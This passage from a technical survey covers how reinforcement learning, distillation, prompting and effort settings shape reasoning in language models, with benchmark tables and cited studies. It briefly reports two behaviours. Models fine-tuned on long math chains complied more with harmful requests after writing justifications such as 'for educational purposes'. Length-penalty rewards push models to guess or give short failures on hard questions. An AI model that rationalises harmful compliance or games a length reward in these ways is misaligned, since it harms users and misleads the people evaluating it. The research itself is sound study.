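| "Alright", then the base model's own top token wherever the models differ | 14.7% | 36.7% |
| Trained model's token wherever the models differ | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Nothing (trained model) | 19.3% | 40.0% |

The opening recovers 35% of the gain. The trained model's later choices add another 5.2 percentage points, more than half of the gain. The third row shows that replacing random sampling in those places with the base model's top choice isn't enough, because that choice is usually not good enough. The opening matters less here than the earlier cue experiments on MATH-500 suggested. Those experiments used different models, and AIME problems require much more work after a good start.

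The later choices are also hard to imitate. In one successful response, the base model adds 404 and 405 to get 809. The trained model then supplies "Wait", and the response continues with a check for cases counted twice. But forcing "Wait" by a fixed rule lowered pass@1 to 4.5%, and forcing it after an "Alright" opening lowered it to 0.3%. Words of this kind were a small minority of the replacements. In 38 successful responses to problems the base model had failed 16 times, about three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording.

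This complicates the idea that models learn when to reason. Learning that would include learning when not to write "Wait", which fixed rules don't capture. But the tested rules covered only a few visible words, and nobody knows how many of the ordinary replacements change the course of the solution and how many are harmless paraphrases.

The last comparison gave each method up to 256 attempts, using a separate and larger set of samples:

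| | Base model | Trained model | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, pass@1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, pass@16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, pass@256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, pass@1 | 19.8% | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, pass@256 | 68.3% | 66.8% | 72.5% |

The base and trained 4B models reach about the same pass@256, much as Yue and colleagues would predict, but the combined method solves more problems than either. The trained model had therefore learned more useful choices than its own pass@256 suggests, but it had also lost some of the base model's variety. Choosing one of the two models at random for each whole response, with the proportions set to give the same pass@1, reached only 61.5%, so the benefit depends on combining the models within a response.

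The combined method leads the trained 4B model by 6.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 11.0. It leads the base model by 5.9 points, but that interval runs from −0.3 to 10.7, so the lead could be due to chance. Each method got the same number of attempts, but the combined method used more computation because it runs both models for every token. A program checked only the final answers, so some of the lead may come from lucky guesses. Over 16 attempts, the combined method gave 8.8 different answers per problem and the trained model gave 8.0.

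The experiment supports part of each view. The base model can write nearly all of a good solution, and with enough attempts it solves as many problems as the trained model. But a single attempt usually fails without the right choices at a few points, and in this experiment only the trained model made those choices well. It learned to make them through reinforcement learning. It is unclear whether the choices were entirely new, because the base model may have ranked the same tokens second or third.

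### Why frontier models remain an open case

Nobody outside the companies can repeat these comparisons on models such as OpenAI's o1, because outsiders cannot draw hundreds of samples from the model as it was just before reinforcement learning. They also don't know what was in its training text, so they could not tell whether a solution that appears new after reinforcement learning is a variation on thousands of documents, or whether one that the base model already writes is memorised. The argument over Qwen and MATH-500 shows that this is hard to judge even when anyone can download the model.

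The amount of training may also matter. The experiments with Countdown, random rewards and borrowed tokens used between 250 and 460 steps of reinforcement learning. The trillion-parameter run lasted thousands of steps, and its pass@1,024 changed in a way that short runs on small models might not show. OpenAI hasn't published how long it trained o1 or on what problems. Yue and colleagues suggest that larger-scale training, or training in which a model acts and gets responses from its surroundings, might overcome the limits they found.

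For models trained like R1, the right comparison is unclear because R1's worked examples included chains from R1-Zero. Even if R1 shows little gain in pass@k over its fine-tuned starting point, reward may still have produced the reasoning earlier, when R1-Zero was trained. Comparing R1 with the original base model would measure the combined effect of examples and reward.

The usual tests are now too easy to allow much of a comparison. Tang and colleagues list a score of 98.3% for GPT-5.5 on the 2026 AIME. At that level, pass@1 and pass@256 can hardly differ, whatever the model learned from its reward. A useful test would need problems that the base model still fails after hundreds of attempts, with solutions that a program can check step by step. It would also need a complete record of the training text. Charlie Zhang and colleagues had one only because they generated all the text themselves,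 for models of 100 million parameters.

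## Copying one model's chains into another

If a good reasoning model already exists, a developer can make another one without reinforcement learning, through distillation. The developer collects hard questions, has the existing model (the teacher) write a chain of thought and an answer for each, discards responses that fail some check, and fine-tunes a second model (the student) on the rest. The training works as it did with GSM8K's human-written solutions, but there are far more chains, and they include the detours that people leave out.

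Distillation also takes very little computation. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model for 26 minutes on 16 processors, after which it could compete with o1-preview at competition mathematics. The expensive part was making the teacher, an experimental reasoning version of Gemini, and Google had already paid for that.

### DeepSeek's distilled models

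Along with R1, DeepSeek released smaller models that it had fine-tuned on about 800,000 samples but did not train with reinforcement learning. The table compares one of them with two other student models of the same size. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), Bespoke-32B was trained on about 17,000 of R1's chains, which Bespoke Labs had filtered by checking the math answers and running the code. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 PhD-level science questions.

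| | Training examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (no distillation) | 0 | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1-32B, without length control | 1,000 | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| Bespoke-32B | 17,000 | 63.3% | 93.0% | 58.1% |
| R1-Distill-32B | 800,000 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1 (the teacher) | | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |

DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning directly on a Qwen base model with 32 billion parameters. According to the R1 report, the resulting model scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME, about 26 points below the distilled model of the same size. This suggests that a small model gains more from copying a strong teacher's chains than from developing its own through reinforcement learning. But the comparison leaves out the reinforcement learning needed to train R1, which generated the chains that the distilled model copied.

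Distillation and reinforcement learning also work well together. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) compared models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 12 tests. DeepSeek's distilled 7B model averaged 42.9%, while two models that other developers made by training it further with reinforcement learning averaged 52.9% and 51.6%. When good chains are scarce, reinforcement learning may even be the better choice for a small model, as *LIMR* (2025) found when it compared the method with fine-tuning on limited data.

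### s1 and LIMO

Muennighoff and colleagues started with 59,029 questions and selected 1,000. They removed badly formatted questions and any that either of two Qwen models could already solve, then sampled from 50 subject areas, favouring questions with long chains. By their own grading, only 53.6% of the selected chains reached the correct answer. They kept the wrong ones because they wanted the student to learn the reasoning process.

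The selection seems to have mattered. Training on 1,000 random examples gave 36.7% on AIME, and training on 1,000 chosen only for variety gave 26.7%, compared with 50.0% for the full selection method. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3%, which is one more question out of 30. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from −13 to +20 points, so the experiment can't show whether the other 58,000 examples helped.

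Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, used 817 examples, chosen from tens of millions of problems by keeping those that even strong reasoning models often failed. Their student model, also built on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, scored 57.1% on AIME and 94.8% on MATH-500. They measured the starting model at 16.5% on AIME, ten points below Muennighoff and colleagues' figure for the same model, so differences of a few points between the two projects' scores mean little.

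The same 817 examples helped Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model of the same size and design, much less. It reached 10.0% on AIME and about 60% on MATH-500. Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to the newer model's better pretraining data, especially in mathematics and code. The two models may differ in other ways, but the result shows that the examples alone didn't supply the ability. Muennighoff and colleagues reach the same conclusion about s1, arguing that the model had already seen large amounts of reasoning in pretraining and that the 1,000 examples activated that ability.

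For comparison, LIMO also trained the same starting model on 100,000 solutions from NuminaMath, a collection of competition problems, and that version scored 6.5% on AIME. The difference has more to do with the kind of solution than the number. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) found that training on about 4,600 short NuminaMath solutions lowered a model's MATH-500 score from 84.8% to 70.4%, while training on the same number of long chains raised it to 89.2%. Short, polished solutions had similarly lowered performance in the control for Reinforcement Pre-Training.

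### Extending or ending the chain

Muennighoff and colleagues also gave s1 a simple length control, which they call budget forcing. To shorten the chain, the software inserts the marker that ends the reasoning, and the model has to answer. To lengthen it, the software blocks that marker and adds "Wait" instead. In one example, the model first counts two r's in "raspberry". After the software adds "Wait", the model rereads the question and finds three.

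Adding "Wait" raised s1's AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7%, a gain of two questions out of 30. The gain levelled off by the sixth "Wait", and blocking the end-of-thinking marker too often sent the model into repetitive loops. "Hmm" and "Alternatively", each added twice, gave no gain on AIME.

*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) later found that adding "Wait" sometimes helped, sometimes hurt and usually left the answer unchanged. It attributes most of the rise in accuracy with thinking time to cutting chains short. A model forced to stop early scores badly, so raising the token limit appears to improve it, up to the length it would have written anyway. o1's curve is different because reinforcement learning had trained the model to use longer chains.

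### How much data helps

The results from s1 and LIMO suggest that a thousand examples are enough. For smaller students they clearly aren't. Guha and colleagues' project produced a series of 7-billion-parameter models from ever larger open datasets:

| Model | Training examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-Stratos-7B | 17,000 | 14.3% | 12.7% |
| OpenThinker-7B | 114,000 | 29.3% | 25.3% |
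| OpenThinker2-7B | 1 million | 60.7% | 38.7% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 1.2 million | 69.0% | 53.3% |

The starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scored 15.0% on the 2024 AIME, so training on 17,000 chains had not improved its score. Training on the same chains had raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score to 63.3%. The datasets also got better from one version to the next, most clearly between the last two, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of dataset size.

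Two papers from 2026 suggest that many earlier experiments made too few passes over their training data. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) kept the number of training updates at 51,200 but used fewer examples and repeated them more often. Olmo-3-7B averaged 17% on AIME and GPQA after one pass over 51,200 chains, but 39% after 32 passes over 1,600. After those 32 passes, it could predict practically every token of its training data, normally a sign of harmful overfitting.

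Part of the explanation is that the models had to learn to finish, because a response cut off before it reaches an answer is no use, however good the reasoning. After one pass, 24% of responses ended within the 30,000-token limit, compared with 89% after 32 passes.

New data can still help when chains are repeated, though. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model in three ways, each for 640 updates. One pass over 20,000 chains gave 48.0% on AIME, and eight passes over 2,500 gave 61.7%. Eight passes over all 20,000, with larger batches, gave 66.0%, but that run processed eight times as much text as either of the others.

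### Choosing the questions, the chains and the teacher

Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments on these choices, most of them with 31,600 examples and the same 7-billion-parameter student. The source of the questions made a large difference. The student averaged 41.3% across all tests when its programming questions came from the two best sources, but 36.4% when they came from a mix of the best 16.

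Harder questions helped too. For programming, the best filter had a language model rate each question's difficulty and kept the hardest. For mathematics and science, keeping the questions to which a model gave the longest answers worked better. These filters added about four points in mathematics and six in programming compared with choosing questions at random. Using sets of 500 problems, Ye and colleagues found that replacing easy competition questions with old AIME questions raised the 2024 AIME score by 16 points, to 51.5%. Some of that gain may come from training on the same kind of exam, but the harder set also gave the best score on MATH-500.

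With a fixed number of chains, having many different questions matters less than one might expect. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) sampled 128 chains for each of 500 questions and four for each of 16,000, then kept the correct ones. Students trained on the two sets did about equally well on five mathematics tests. Guha and colleagues settled on 16 chains per question, which let them get more training data from a good set of questions without finding new ones.

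The best teacher was QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, even though it scored 8 points below R1 on GPQA Diamond and 23 points below it on a set of engineering entrance exam questions. Students trained on its chains averaged about two points higher than those trained on R1's. Nobody has established why. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes work in which teachers that reason directly towards an answer produce better students than teachers that explore many branches. A very weak teacher does limit what students gain from more training. In Kopiczko and colleagues' experiments, quadrupling the training budget raised the best average from 26.1% to 35.5% with an 8-billion-parameter teacher, but lowered it slightly, from 21.6% to 20.8%, with a 0.6-billion-parameter one.

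Developers usually discard chains that end in a wrong answer, but it's surprisingly hard to show that this helps. Guha and colleagues tried several filters on mathematics answers, and none worked better than discarding half the answers at random. Yu, Liang and colleagues trained some student models only on correct chains and others only on wrong ones. The models trained on wrong chains reached 97.7% of the others' accuracy in mathematics and 94.7% of the others' improvement over the starting models.

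Correctness may still matter, for two reasons. Wrong chains tend to come from harder questions, which are better training material, and this benefit may offset the harm done by the errors. Whether checking answers helps may also depend on the student model. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* reports that in later OpenThoughts experiments, checking helped students with 32 billion parameters and hurt those with 7 billion.

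### Wrong digits and shuffled steps

A wrong chain still contains many correct steps. To find out which parts of a chain a student needs, Li and colleagues damaged them deliberately. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct chains from a preview version of QwQ-32B, then repeated the training with altered copies. The scores are averages over four mathematics tests:

| Training chains | Average accuracy |
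|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 56.7% |
| Correct chains | 66.3% |
| Chains with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All phrases like "wait" and "but" removed | 63.0% |
| Two thirds of the steps shuffled | 57.2% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that students learn the structure of a chain and hardly depend on its content. Shuffling the chains removed all of the benefit, even though the sentences stayed the same. After training on shuffled chains, students wrote even longer responses than after training on correct ones, and more than 92% of these responses began with a phrase such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", when there was nothing yet to reconsider.

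Digit frequencies could explain why accuracy barely changes when up to 70% of digits are random and then collapses. At 70%, the correct digit still appears 37% of the time (30% untouched plus 7% by chance), while each of the nine wrong digits appears only 7% of the time. A student that learns these frequencies still assigns the correct digit by far the highest probability. When all the digits are random, each appears 10% of the time, so the student can't learn which one is correct. The experiment tested random errors, which largely cancel out, and a teacher that made the same mistake every time could do more harm.

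Yu, Liang and colleagues checked whether student models memorise the wrong answers they train on. They tested a 4-billion-parameter student on its training questions, for which it had seen only wrong chains. Its accuracy rose from about 13% to 34.6%, nearly as high as the 36.4% reached with correct chains. If the student had mainly memorised answers, its accuracy would have fallen.

In standard fine-tuning, the tokens the student finds least likely influence it most. The method minimises −log p for each token, where p is the probability the student gives it. This pushes up the token's score inside the network in proportion to 1 − p. Some researchers minimise −p instead, which makes the push proportional to p(1 − p). At p = 0.01, the push is 0.99 with the standard method and about 0.01 with the alternative. Yu, Liang and colleagues found that the alternative worked better on simple chains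 but worse on long, complex ones. A plausible reason is that backtracking or a check often begins with a token the student wouldn't have chosen.

This also suggests a way for companies to protect their models from being copied. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) proposes removing self-talk from a chain before showing it to users, because self-talk gives readers little information but strongly affects a student model's training. Removing it lowered the score of Li and colleagues' student by only about three points, so this may not give much protection on its own.

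### Chains from the wrong maze

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, went further and trained on chains that had nothing to do with the question. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), they trained small transformers from scratch to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. Each chain recorded a run of A*, a standard search algorithm, listing every square it considered, the distance travelled so far and an estimate of the distance left. This meant a program could check every step, which isn't possible with R1's chains.

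They then gave each maze the record from a different maze, followed by the correct path for the original one. On mazes without loops, models solved 10.0% when trained on paths alone, 79.9% when trained with the correct records, and 83.3% when trained with the swapped records. On a second kind of maze, models solved 89.1% with swapped records and 56.2% with correct ones. Reinforcement learning with GRPO later raised the models trained with swapped records to 99.5% on the first kind and 98.5% on the second, although they still never wrote a valid record.

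This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, whose student model got worse when steps came from other problems. One difference is consistency. Swapped records are irrelevant but whole, and all have the same form, whereas Li and colleagues joined unrelated steps into chains that contradicted themselves. Valmeekam and colleagues found support for the role of consistency when they swapped only some of the records, and accuracy first fell, then recovered as the swapped share approached 100%.

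The task probably matters as well. In He and colleagues' rotation task, which has to be worked through in sequence, models with meaningless chains could only guess. The maze models evidently find the path without using the record's content, although training on answers alone didn't teach them to, just as it didn't teach Bai and colleagues' network to multiply. It's unclear what the irrelevant record contributes, but the maze result shows that a chain can improve accuracy without being the reasoning that leads to the answer.

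### Students that copy only the style

Small models often learn to write long chains without learning to use them. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) finds that small models can perform worse when trained on long chains or by large teachers than when trained on shorter chains or by smaller teachers. The problem is greater for base models than for instruction-tuned ones, and smaller for models that specialise in mathematics. *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing* (2026) likewise reports that longer chains and more thinking time lowered performance when little memory was available for training.

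*Ministral 3* (2026) describes this problem in a 3-billion-parameter model. Ordinary fine-tuning on chains made the model brittle and wordy, and some of its responses never ended. Its developers switched to logit distillation, in which the student learns the teacher's probabilities for all possible next tokens instead of only the token in the text. This reduced the wordiness and made the later reinforcement learning more stable. According to Yu and Guo's survey, other developers mix in short chains or first train a medium-sized model to act as the teacher.

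Li and colleagues found that a large student could also copy the style of the chains without becoming more accurate. When they trained it on chains with two thirds of the steps deleted, it used words like "wait" 45 times as often as the starting model and wrote nine times as much, but its average accuracy fell to 53.5%.

Students can also pick up a teacher's weaknesses. Li and colleagues' teacher, the QwQ preview model, scored 19.1% on grade-school mathematics in languages other than English, compared with 42.3% for the starting model. After training on 17,000 of the teacher's chains, the student scored 33.0%. The student kept most of its ability to follow instructions, though, scoring 75.8% compared with the teacher's 42.5%.

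### Transfer to new tasks

If student models mainly learn habits, those habits should also help outside mathematics. Many researchers believed otherwise because of a 2025 result by Chu and colleagues, summarized as "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" (SFT is supervised fine-tuning). On a number game and navigation tasks, models trained with SFT got steadily worse at variants they hadn't trained on, while the gains from reinforcement learning carried over to those variants. Ren and colleagues point out that those experiments didn't use long chains of thought.

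They first reproduced the pessimistic result. One pass over 20,000 long mathematics chains made Qwen3-14B-Base much better at mathematics but only slightly better at science and programming, and worse at following instructions. When they kept training, performance outside mathematics typically dipped before recovering and rising above its starting level, so researchers who stopped early would have measured the dip. Responses grew much longer and then shrank again.

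After eight passes, the type of training data made a large difference:

| Training data | AIME 2024 | Science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 44.1% | 37.5% |
| Mathematics, long chains | 66.0% | 63.3% | 55.1% |
| Same questions, final summary only | 17.0% | 48.3% | 40.3% |
| NuminaMath solutions | 14.0% | 38.4% | 20.4% |
| Countdown, long chains | 41.7% | 53.0% | 43.8% |

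The last row is the best evidence that something general carries over. Countdown, the number game from Gandhi and colleagues' experiments, involves only basic arithmetic, so the model can't have learned any science from its chains, but they contain a lot of checking and starting again. Weaker models gained much less from long chains, and some got worse even at mathematics.

After training on long chains, models also complied with more harmful requests, even though the training data was only about mathematics. They often wrote a justification in the chain first, such as that the answer was "for educational purposes". Training on the same questions without long chains reduced safety much less, so the habit of reasoning at length seems to be responsible.

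Ren and colleagues' main experiments don't include reinforcement learning, so they show that fine-tuning can transfer, but not that it transfers as well as reinforcement learning does. The survey reports mixed results on this comparison. In one study, fine-tuning on chains with varied prompts generalised better than reinforcement learning. In others, models that learned from perfect shortest solutions never acquired backtracking, while reinforcement learning did produce it. The lack of backtracking fits the rest of the evidence on distillation, since a student model can't copy a habit that its examples don't show.

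Most developers use both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but the student that performs best after fine-tuning isn't always the best starting point for reinforcement learning. Several studies in the survey find that a version from before fine-tuning has finished improves more in the second stage, probably because its responses still vary enough for some to earn more reward than others. Researchers have also proposed many ways of merging the two stages, but some of the reported gains came from bugs in the training software. Once these were fixed, fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning did best.

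## Steering a trained model: when, how long and about what it reasons

A user may want a reasoning model to reason less on a simple question, reason more on a hard one, or consider something specific, such as a safety rule. Users can change the prompt and, in most current models, an effort setting. Developers can also add training examples. Changing the prompt is the easiest of these methods, but its effects are the least predictable.

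### Worked examples in a reasoning model's prompt

In 2022, eight worked examples tripled PaLM's score on GSM8K. But according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's own report on R1, few-shot prompting "consistently degrades" that model's performance, and users should just describe the problem and the output format they want. OpenAI's documentation for o1, as quoted by VentureBeat, gave a milder warning that examples "may not enhance performance and can sometimes hinder it". OpenAI later advised users to start without examples and add some if needed, The Decoder reported.

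The examples themselves could be the problem. Those in older benchmarks are short solutions written for weaker models, and a reasoning model that imitates them writes shorter chains than it otherwise would. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Harm to Help* by supplying good examples. For each test question, a program found the most similar question in a large collection and added it to the prompt with a long chain written by R1. One example lowered accuracy on the 2025 AIME by roughly 6 to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA Diamond, the loss was 1 to 5% with one example and 4 to 8% with three. Two of the five models had already learned from R1's chains, so an unfamiliar style can't explain their losses.

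Haonan Wang and colleagues blame copying and a failure to adapt the method. In one question, people choose seats in a row of 16 chairs so that nobody has a neighbour on both sides. The worked example listed forbidden pairs one by one. The model should have listed forbidden groups of three, but it ruled out any two people sitting together.

Another of their cases is less convincing. The question is about eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The model took from its example the idea of two groups of digits that each add up to 18, which the paper treats as a mistake. But the step is correct. The eight digits add up to 36, and divisibility by 11 requires the digits in odd positions and those in even positions to have sums that differ by a multiple of 11. The only possible split is 18 and 18. (The last digit also has to be even.)

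An example in the prompt can affect both the model's chain and its answer. To separate the two effects, the researchers kept the example in the prompt while the model wrote its chain, then removed it before the model answered. Scores were higher than when the example stayed throughout, but lower than with no example, so some of the harm came from the example's effect on the chain.

They then had the model compare the two questions, write down which strategy carried over, and solve the new question without seeing the example. Together with a round of revision, this raised a distilled 7-billion-parameter model's score by 12.0 points on AIME and 4.8 on GPQA compared with using no example. OpenAI's o1-mini gained 2.7 and 1.7 points on the same tests. The procedure takes several extra rounds of generation, but it also beat other ways of using extra computation.

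*Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) seems to contradict all this. It reports that prompts with worked steps helped reasoning models in most settings, and that a single example was usually best. On the 2024 AIME, one example raised the 32-billion-parameter distilled R1 model's score by 467%. That multiplies the score by 5.67, so the baseline can't have been above 18%, yet DeepSeek had measured 72.6% for this model without examples. The baseline prompt probably kept the model from reasoning as it normally would, and the example corrected this.

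Better evidence that examples help comes from classification. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1 sorted Amazon reviews into five levels, from very negative to very positive, and got 76.77% right with no examples and 91.29% with 30. Examples can show a model exactly where the boundary lies between a dataset's two most positive levels, which it can't work out by reasoning alone. Examples seem to help a reasoning model when they show what the user wants, and to hinder it when they show how to solve a problem it could have solved by itself.

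### "Think step by step" and the tasks that benefit

OpenAI advised users of its o-series models to avoid the phrase "think step by step", since these models write a chain of thought anyway. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025), Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School measured how much such an instruction helps. They asked each model every GPQA Diamond question 25 times. Among the reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini gained about three percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost about three, while responses took 20 to 80% longer. Non-reasoning models gained more on average, but they also missed some questions they had got right without the instruction.

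Even before reasoning models, writing out steps helped only with some tasks. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague et al., 2024) combined results from more than 100 papers with new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. Steps helped a lot with mathematics, logic and symbol manipulation, and very little with most other tasks. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, up to 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the response. We would expect this if the main use of a chain of thought is to carry out calculations too long for a single pass through the model's layers.

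Smaller tests from those years gave similar results. *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (2023) found that reasoning in steps did not generally help models recognise abstract patterns, and on one multiple-choice set it made every model do worse. *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024) compared GPT-4's ratings of social situations with people's. When prompted with "Let's think step by step", GPT-4 sometimes gave no reasons, or gave them only after its rating. When told to give its reasons first, it still matched people's ratings less well than it did without such an instruction.

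These results are about models that had to be prompted to write steps. For reasoning models, a question's difficulty may matter as much as its subject. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) used 160 questions that ask for the most plausible explanation of something. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a downloadable model with effort settings, answered 82.5% correctly at low effort and 86.3% at high effort. Its accuracy rose from 53.8% to 69.2% on the hardest third of the questions, as ranked by how hard people found them, with no such gain on the easiest third. The hardest third has only 52 questions, so the improvement amounts to eight more correct answers, but these questions aren't the mathematical problems that Sprague and colleagues' results would single out.

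### How one model learns several settings

A model reliably follows an instruction to think more or to think less only if training has taught it what the instruction means. *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) compares how the developers of several open models teach their models this.

The simplest control is an on-off switch. After training Qwen3 to write long chains, Alibaba fine-tuned it on prompts containing one of two flags. Responses to the first flag included a chain, while responses to the second had an empty reasoning section and a short answer, so the model learned to match its response to the flag. Software can also insert the empty section itself, a form of prefilling. This is a firmer control than the flag because the model starts writing after the reasoning section has ended.

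For graded settings, developers usually add a label to the prompt during reinforcement learning and make long chains cost more when the label asks for low effort. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek's report on a model it released in September, gives the formula. A line in the prompt requests an effort b between 1 and 100, and each response then receives, in addition to its other rewards, the penalty

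$$r_{\text{len}} = -\min\left\{C,\ k(b)\,\frac{\ell}{L}\right\}, \qquad k(b) = k_0\, e^{-(b-b_{\min})/\tau}$$

Here ℓ is the number of tokens in the chain, L is a reference length and C is the largest possible deduction. The deduction per token, k(b), starts at k₀ for the lowest effort used in training, b_min, and shrinks as the requested effort rises, at a rate set by the constant τ.

DeepSeek doesn't give its constants, so this example uses invented ones: k₀ = 0.4, b_min = 25, τ = 25, C = 0.5 and L = 10,000 tokens. The table compares a chain of 4,000 tokens with one of 12,000.

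| Requested effort | Price k(b) | Penalty, 4,000 tokens | Penalty, 12,000 tokens | Cost of the extra 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.400 | 0.160 | 0.480 | 0.320 |
| 50 | 0.147 | 0.059 | 0.177 | 0.118 |
| 75 | 0.054 | 0.022 | 0.065 | 0.043 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.008 | 0.024 | 0.016 |

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and the extra 8,000 tokens raise the chance of a correct answer from 60% to 70%, adding 0.10 to the expected reward. That gain exceeds the penalty for those tokens only at efforts of 75 and 100, so training favours the longer chain at those levels but not at 25 or 50.

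DeepSeek compares a response only with others to the same question at the same effort setting. It subtracts the group's mean reward, but the report doesn't describe then dividing by the standard deviation, a step in R1's version of GRPO. In a group of one short and one long response, both correct, that division would turn any difference in their penalties into advantages of +1 and −1, whether the difference was 0.320 or 0.016. Training would then push the model equally hard toward short responses at every effort setting.

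The training used only a few effort levels, but the model also responds sensibly to values in between. DeepSeek's public service offers three settings, low, high and max, which stand for 50, 75 and 100. Inkling, a model from the American company Thinking Machines, uses a number between 0 and 1 in much the same way. The company's developer guide, *Thinking effort*, cautions that a higher value doesn't guarantee a longer or more accurate response to any particular question.

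Other developers train a separate model for each setting and then merge them by distillation. According to Raschka, the Chinese company Moonshot trained nine such specialists for Kimi K3, one for each combination of three effort levels and three kinds of task. NVIDIA used a less resource-intensive method for Nemotron 3 Ultra. It fine-tuned the model on medium-effort reasoning chains written by OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, then applied length-based rewards to about 2.5% of the questions during reinforcement learning.

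OpenAI's current documentation lists effort settings from "none" to "max", depending on the model. The company hasn't explained how it trains models to follow them. Raschka suspects it combines fine-tuning with length-dependent rewards.

### What the extra tokens buy

DeepSeek measured V4.1-Flash at efforts from 25 to 100. At the top setting, the model wrote roughly 2.5 times as many tokens as at the bottom one:

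| | Effort 25 | Effort 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of eight reasoning tests | 67.1% | 76.3% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (software engineering) | 66.0% | 74.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (tasks on a command line) | 82.4% | 90.6% |

Suppose a user asks 100 questions like those in the first row, and the model writes 10,000 tokens (an invented figure) per question at effort 25. It uses 1 million tokens and gets about 67 right, or 15,000 tokens per correct answer. At effort 100, it uses 2.5 million tokens and gets about 76 right. The nine or so additional correct answers take 1.5 million more tokens, or about 163,000 each, which is 11 times the average at effort 25.

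If a program can check the answers, the user can save tokens by running all the questions at effort 25, then repeating at effort 100 only the 33 that the program marks wrong. This takes about 1.8 million tokens and should solve at least as many questions as running everything at effort 100.

According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, effort settings of 60 to 80 recover most of the accuracy of the top setting, 100, with less than half the tokens. On agent tasks, the last step up to 100 makes the model's runs 1.6 to 1.8 times as long and improves the results only marginally. DeepSeek presents the effect of effort settings on agent tasks as a skill carried over from answering single questions, but it also used the effort labels when training the model on agent tasks, so this is a weak test of transfer.

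### Chains that run too long or stop too soon

R1 learned to write less on easy questions and more on hard ones without any effort setting, but DeepSeek still saw it overthink simple questions. Its reward did little to discourage this, because a reward for the answer alone scores a correct response of 500 tokens the same as a correct one of 5,000.

Developers can select for brevity directly. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) describes sampling several responses to each problem, fine-tuning on the shortest correct one, and then running reinforcement learning with a length penalty. Choosing the shortest correct response is risky because the model may have skipped a check or guessed, and happened to be right.

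Length penalties can also teach a model to give up on hard questions. Without a penalty, a model learns nothing from a group in which every response is wrong. With one, the shortest response in that group has the highest total reward, so training makes short failures more likely. In the invented example above, if a group were split equally between 4,000-token and 12,000-token failures, their advantages would be +0.16 and −0.16 at effort 25, but only +0.008 and −0.008 at effort 100.

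Kimi K3's rule is harsher. On simple tasks with checkable answers, a correct response earns 1 and a wrong one 0, but any response over the token budget gets −1. A wrong answer within the budget therefore scores higher than a correct one that exceeds it. That makes sense for a user who can't wait, but it rewards the model for guessing when it is about to run out of tokens.

Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5 used a method that avoids part of this problem. Moonshot had found that a model trained with a fixed token budget throughout could lose the ability to benefit from more thinking time. Raschka describes the method as alternating between two phases of reinforcement learning, one with a token budget for each problem and one with the usual maximum length. The budget is based on the lengths of the model's own correct responses and applies only once the model solves that problem often enough, so the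 model learns to solve familiar problems briefly while still practising long solutions. In a test on another Kimi model, the method cut token use by 25 to 30% with little change in scores.

A user can also limit the length of the reasoning from outside the model, as s1's length control did. But He and colleagues found with AIME that cutting the reasoning short can greatly reduce accuracy on hard questions.

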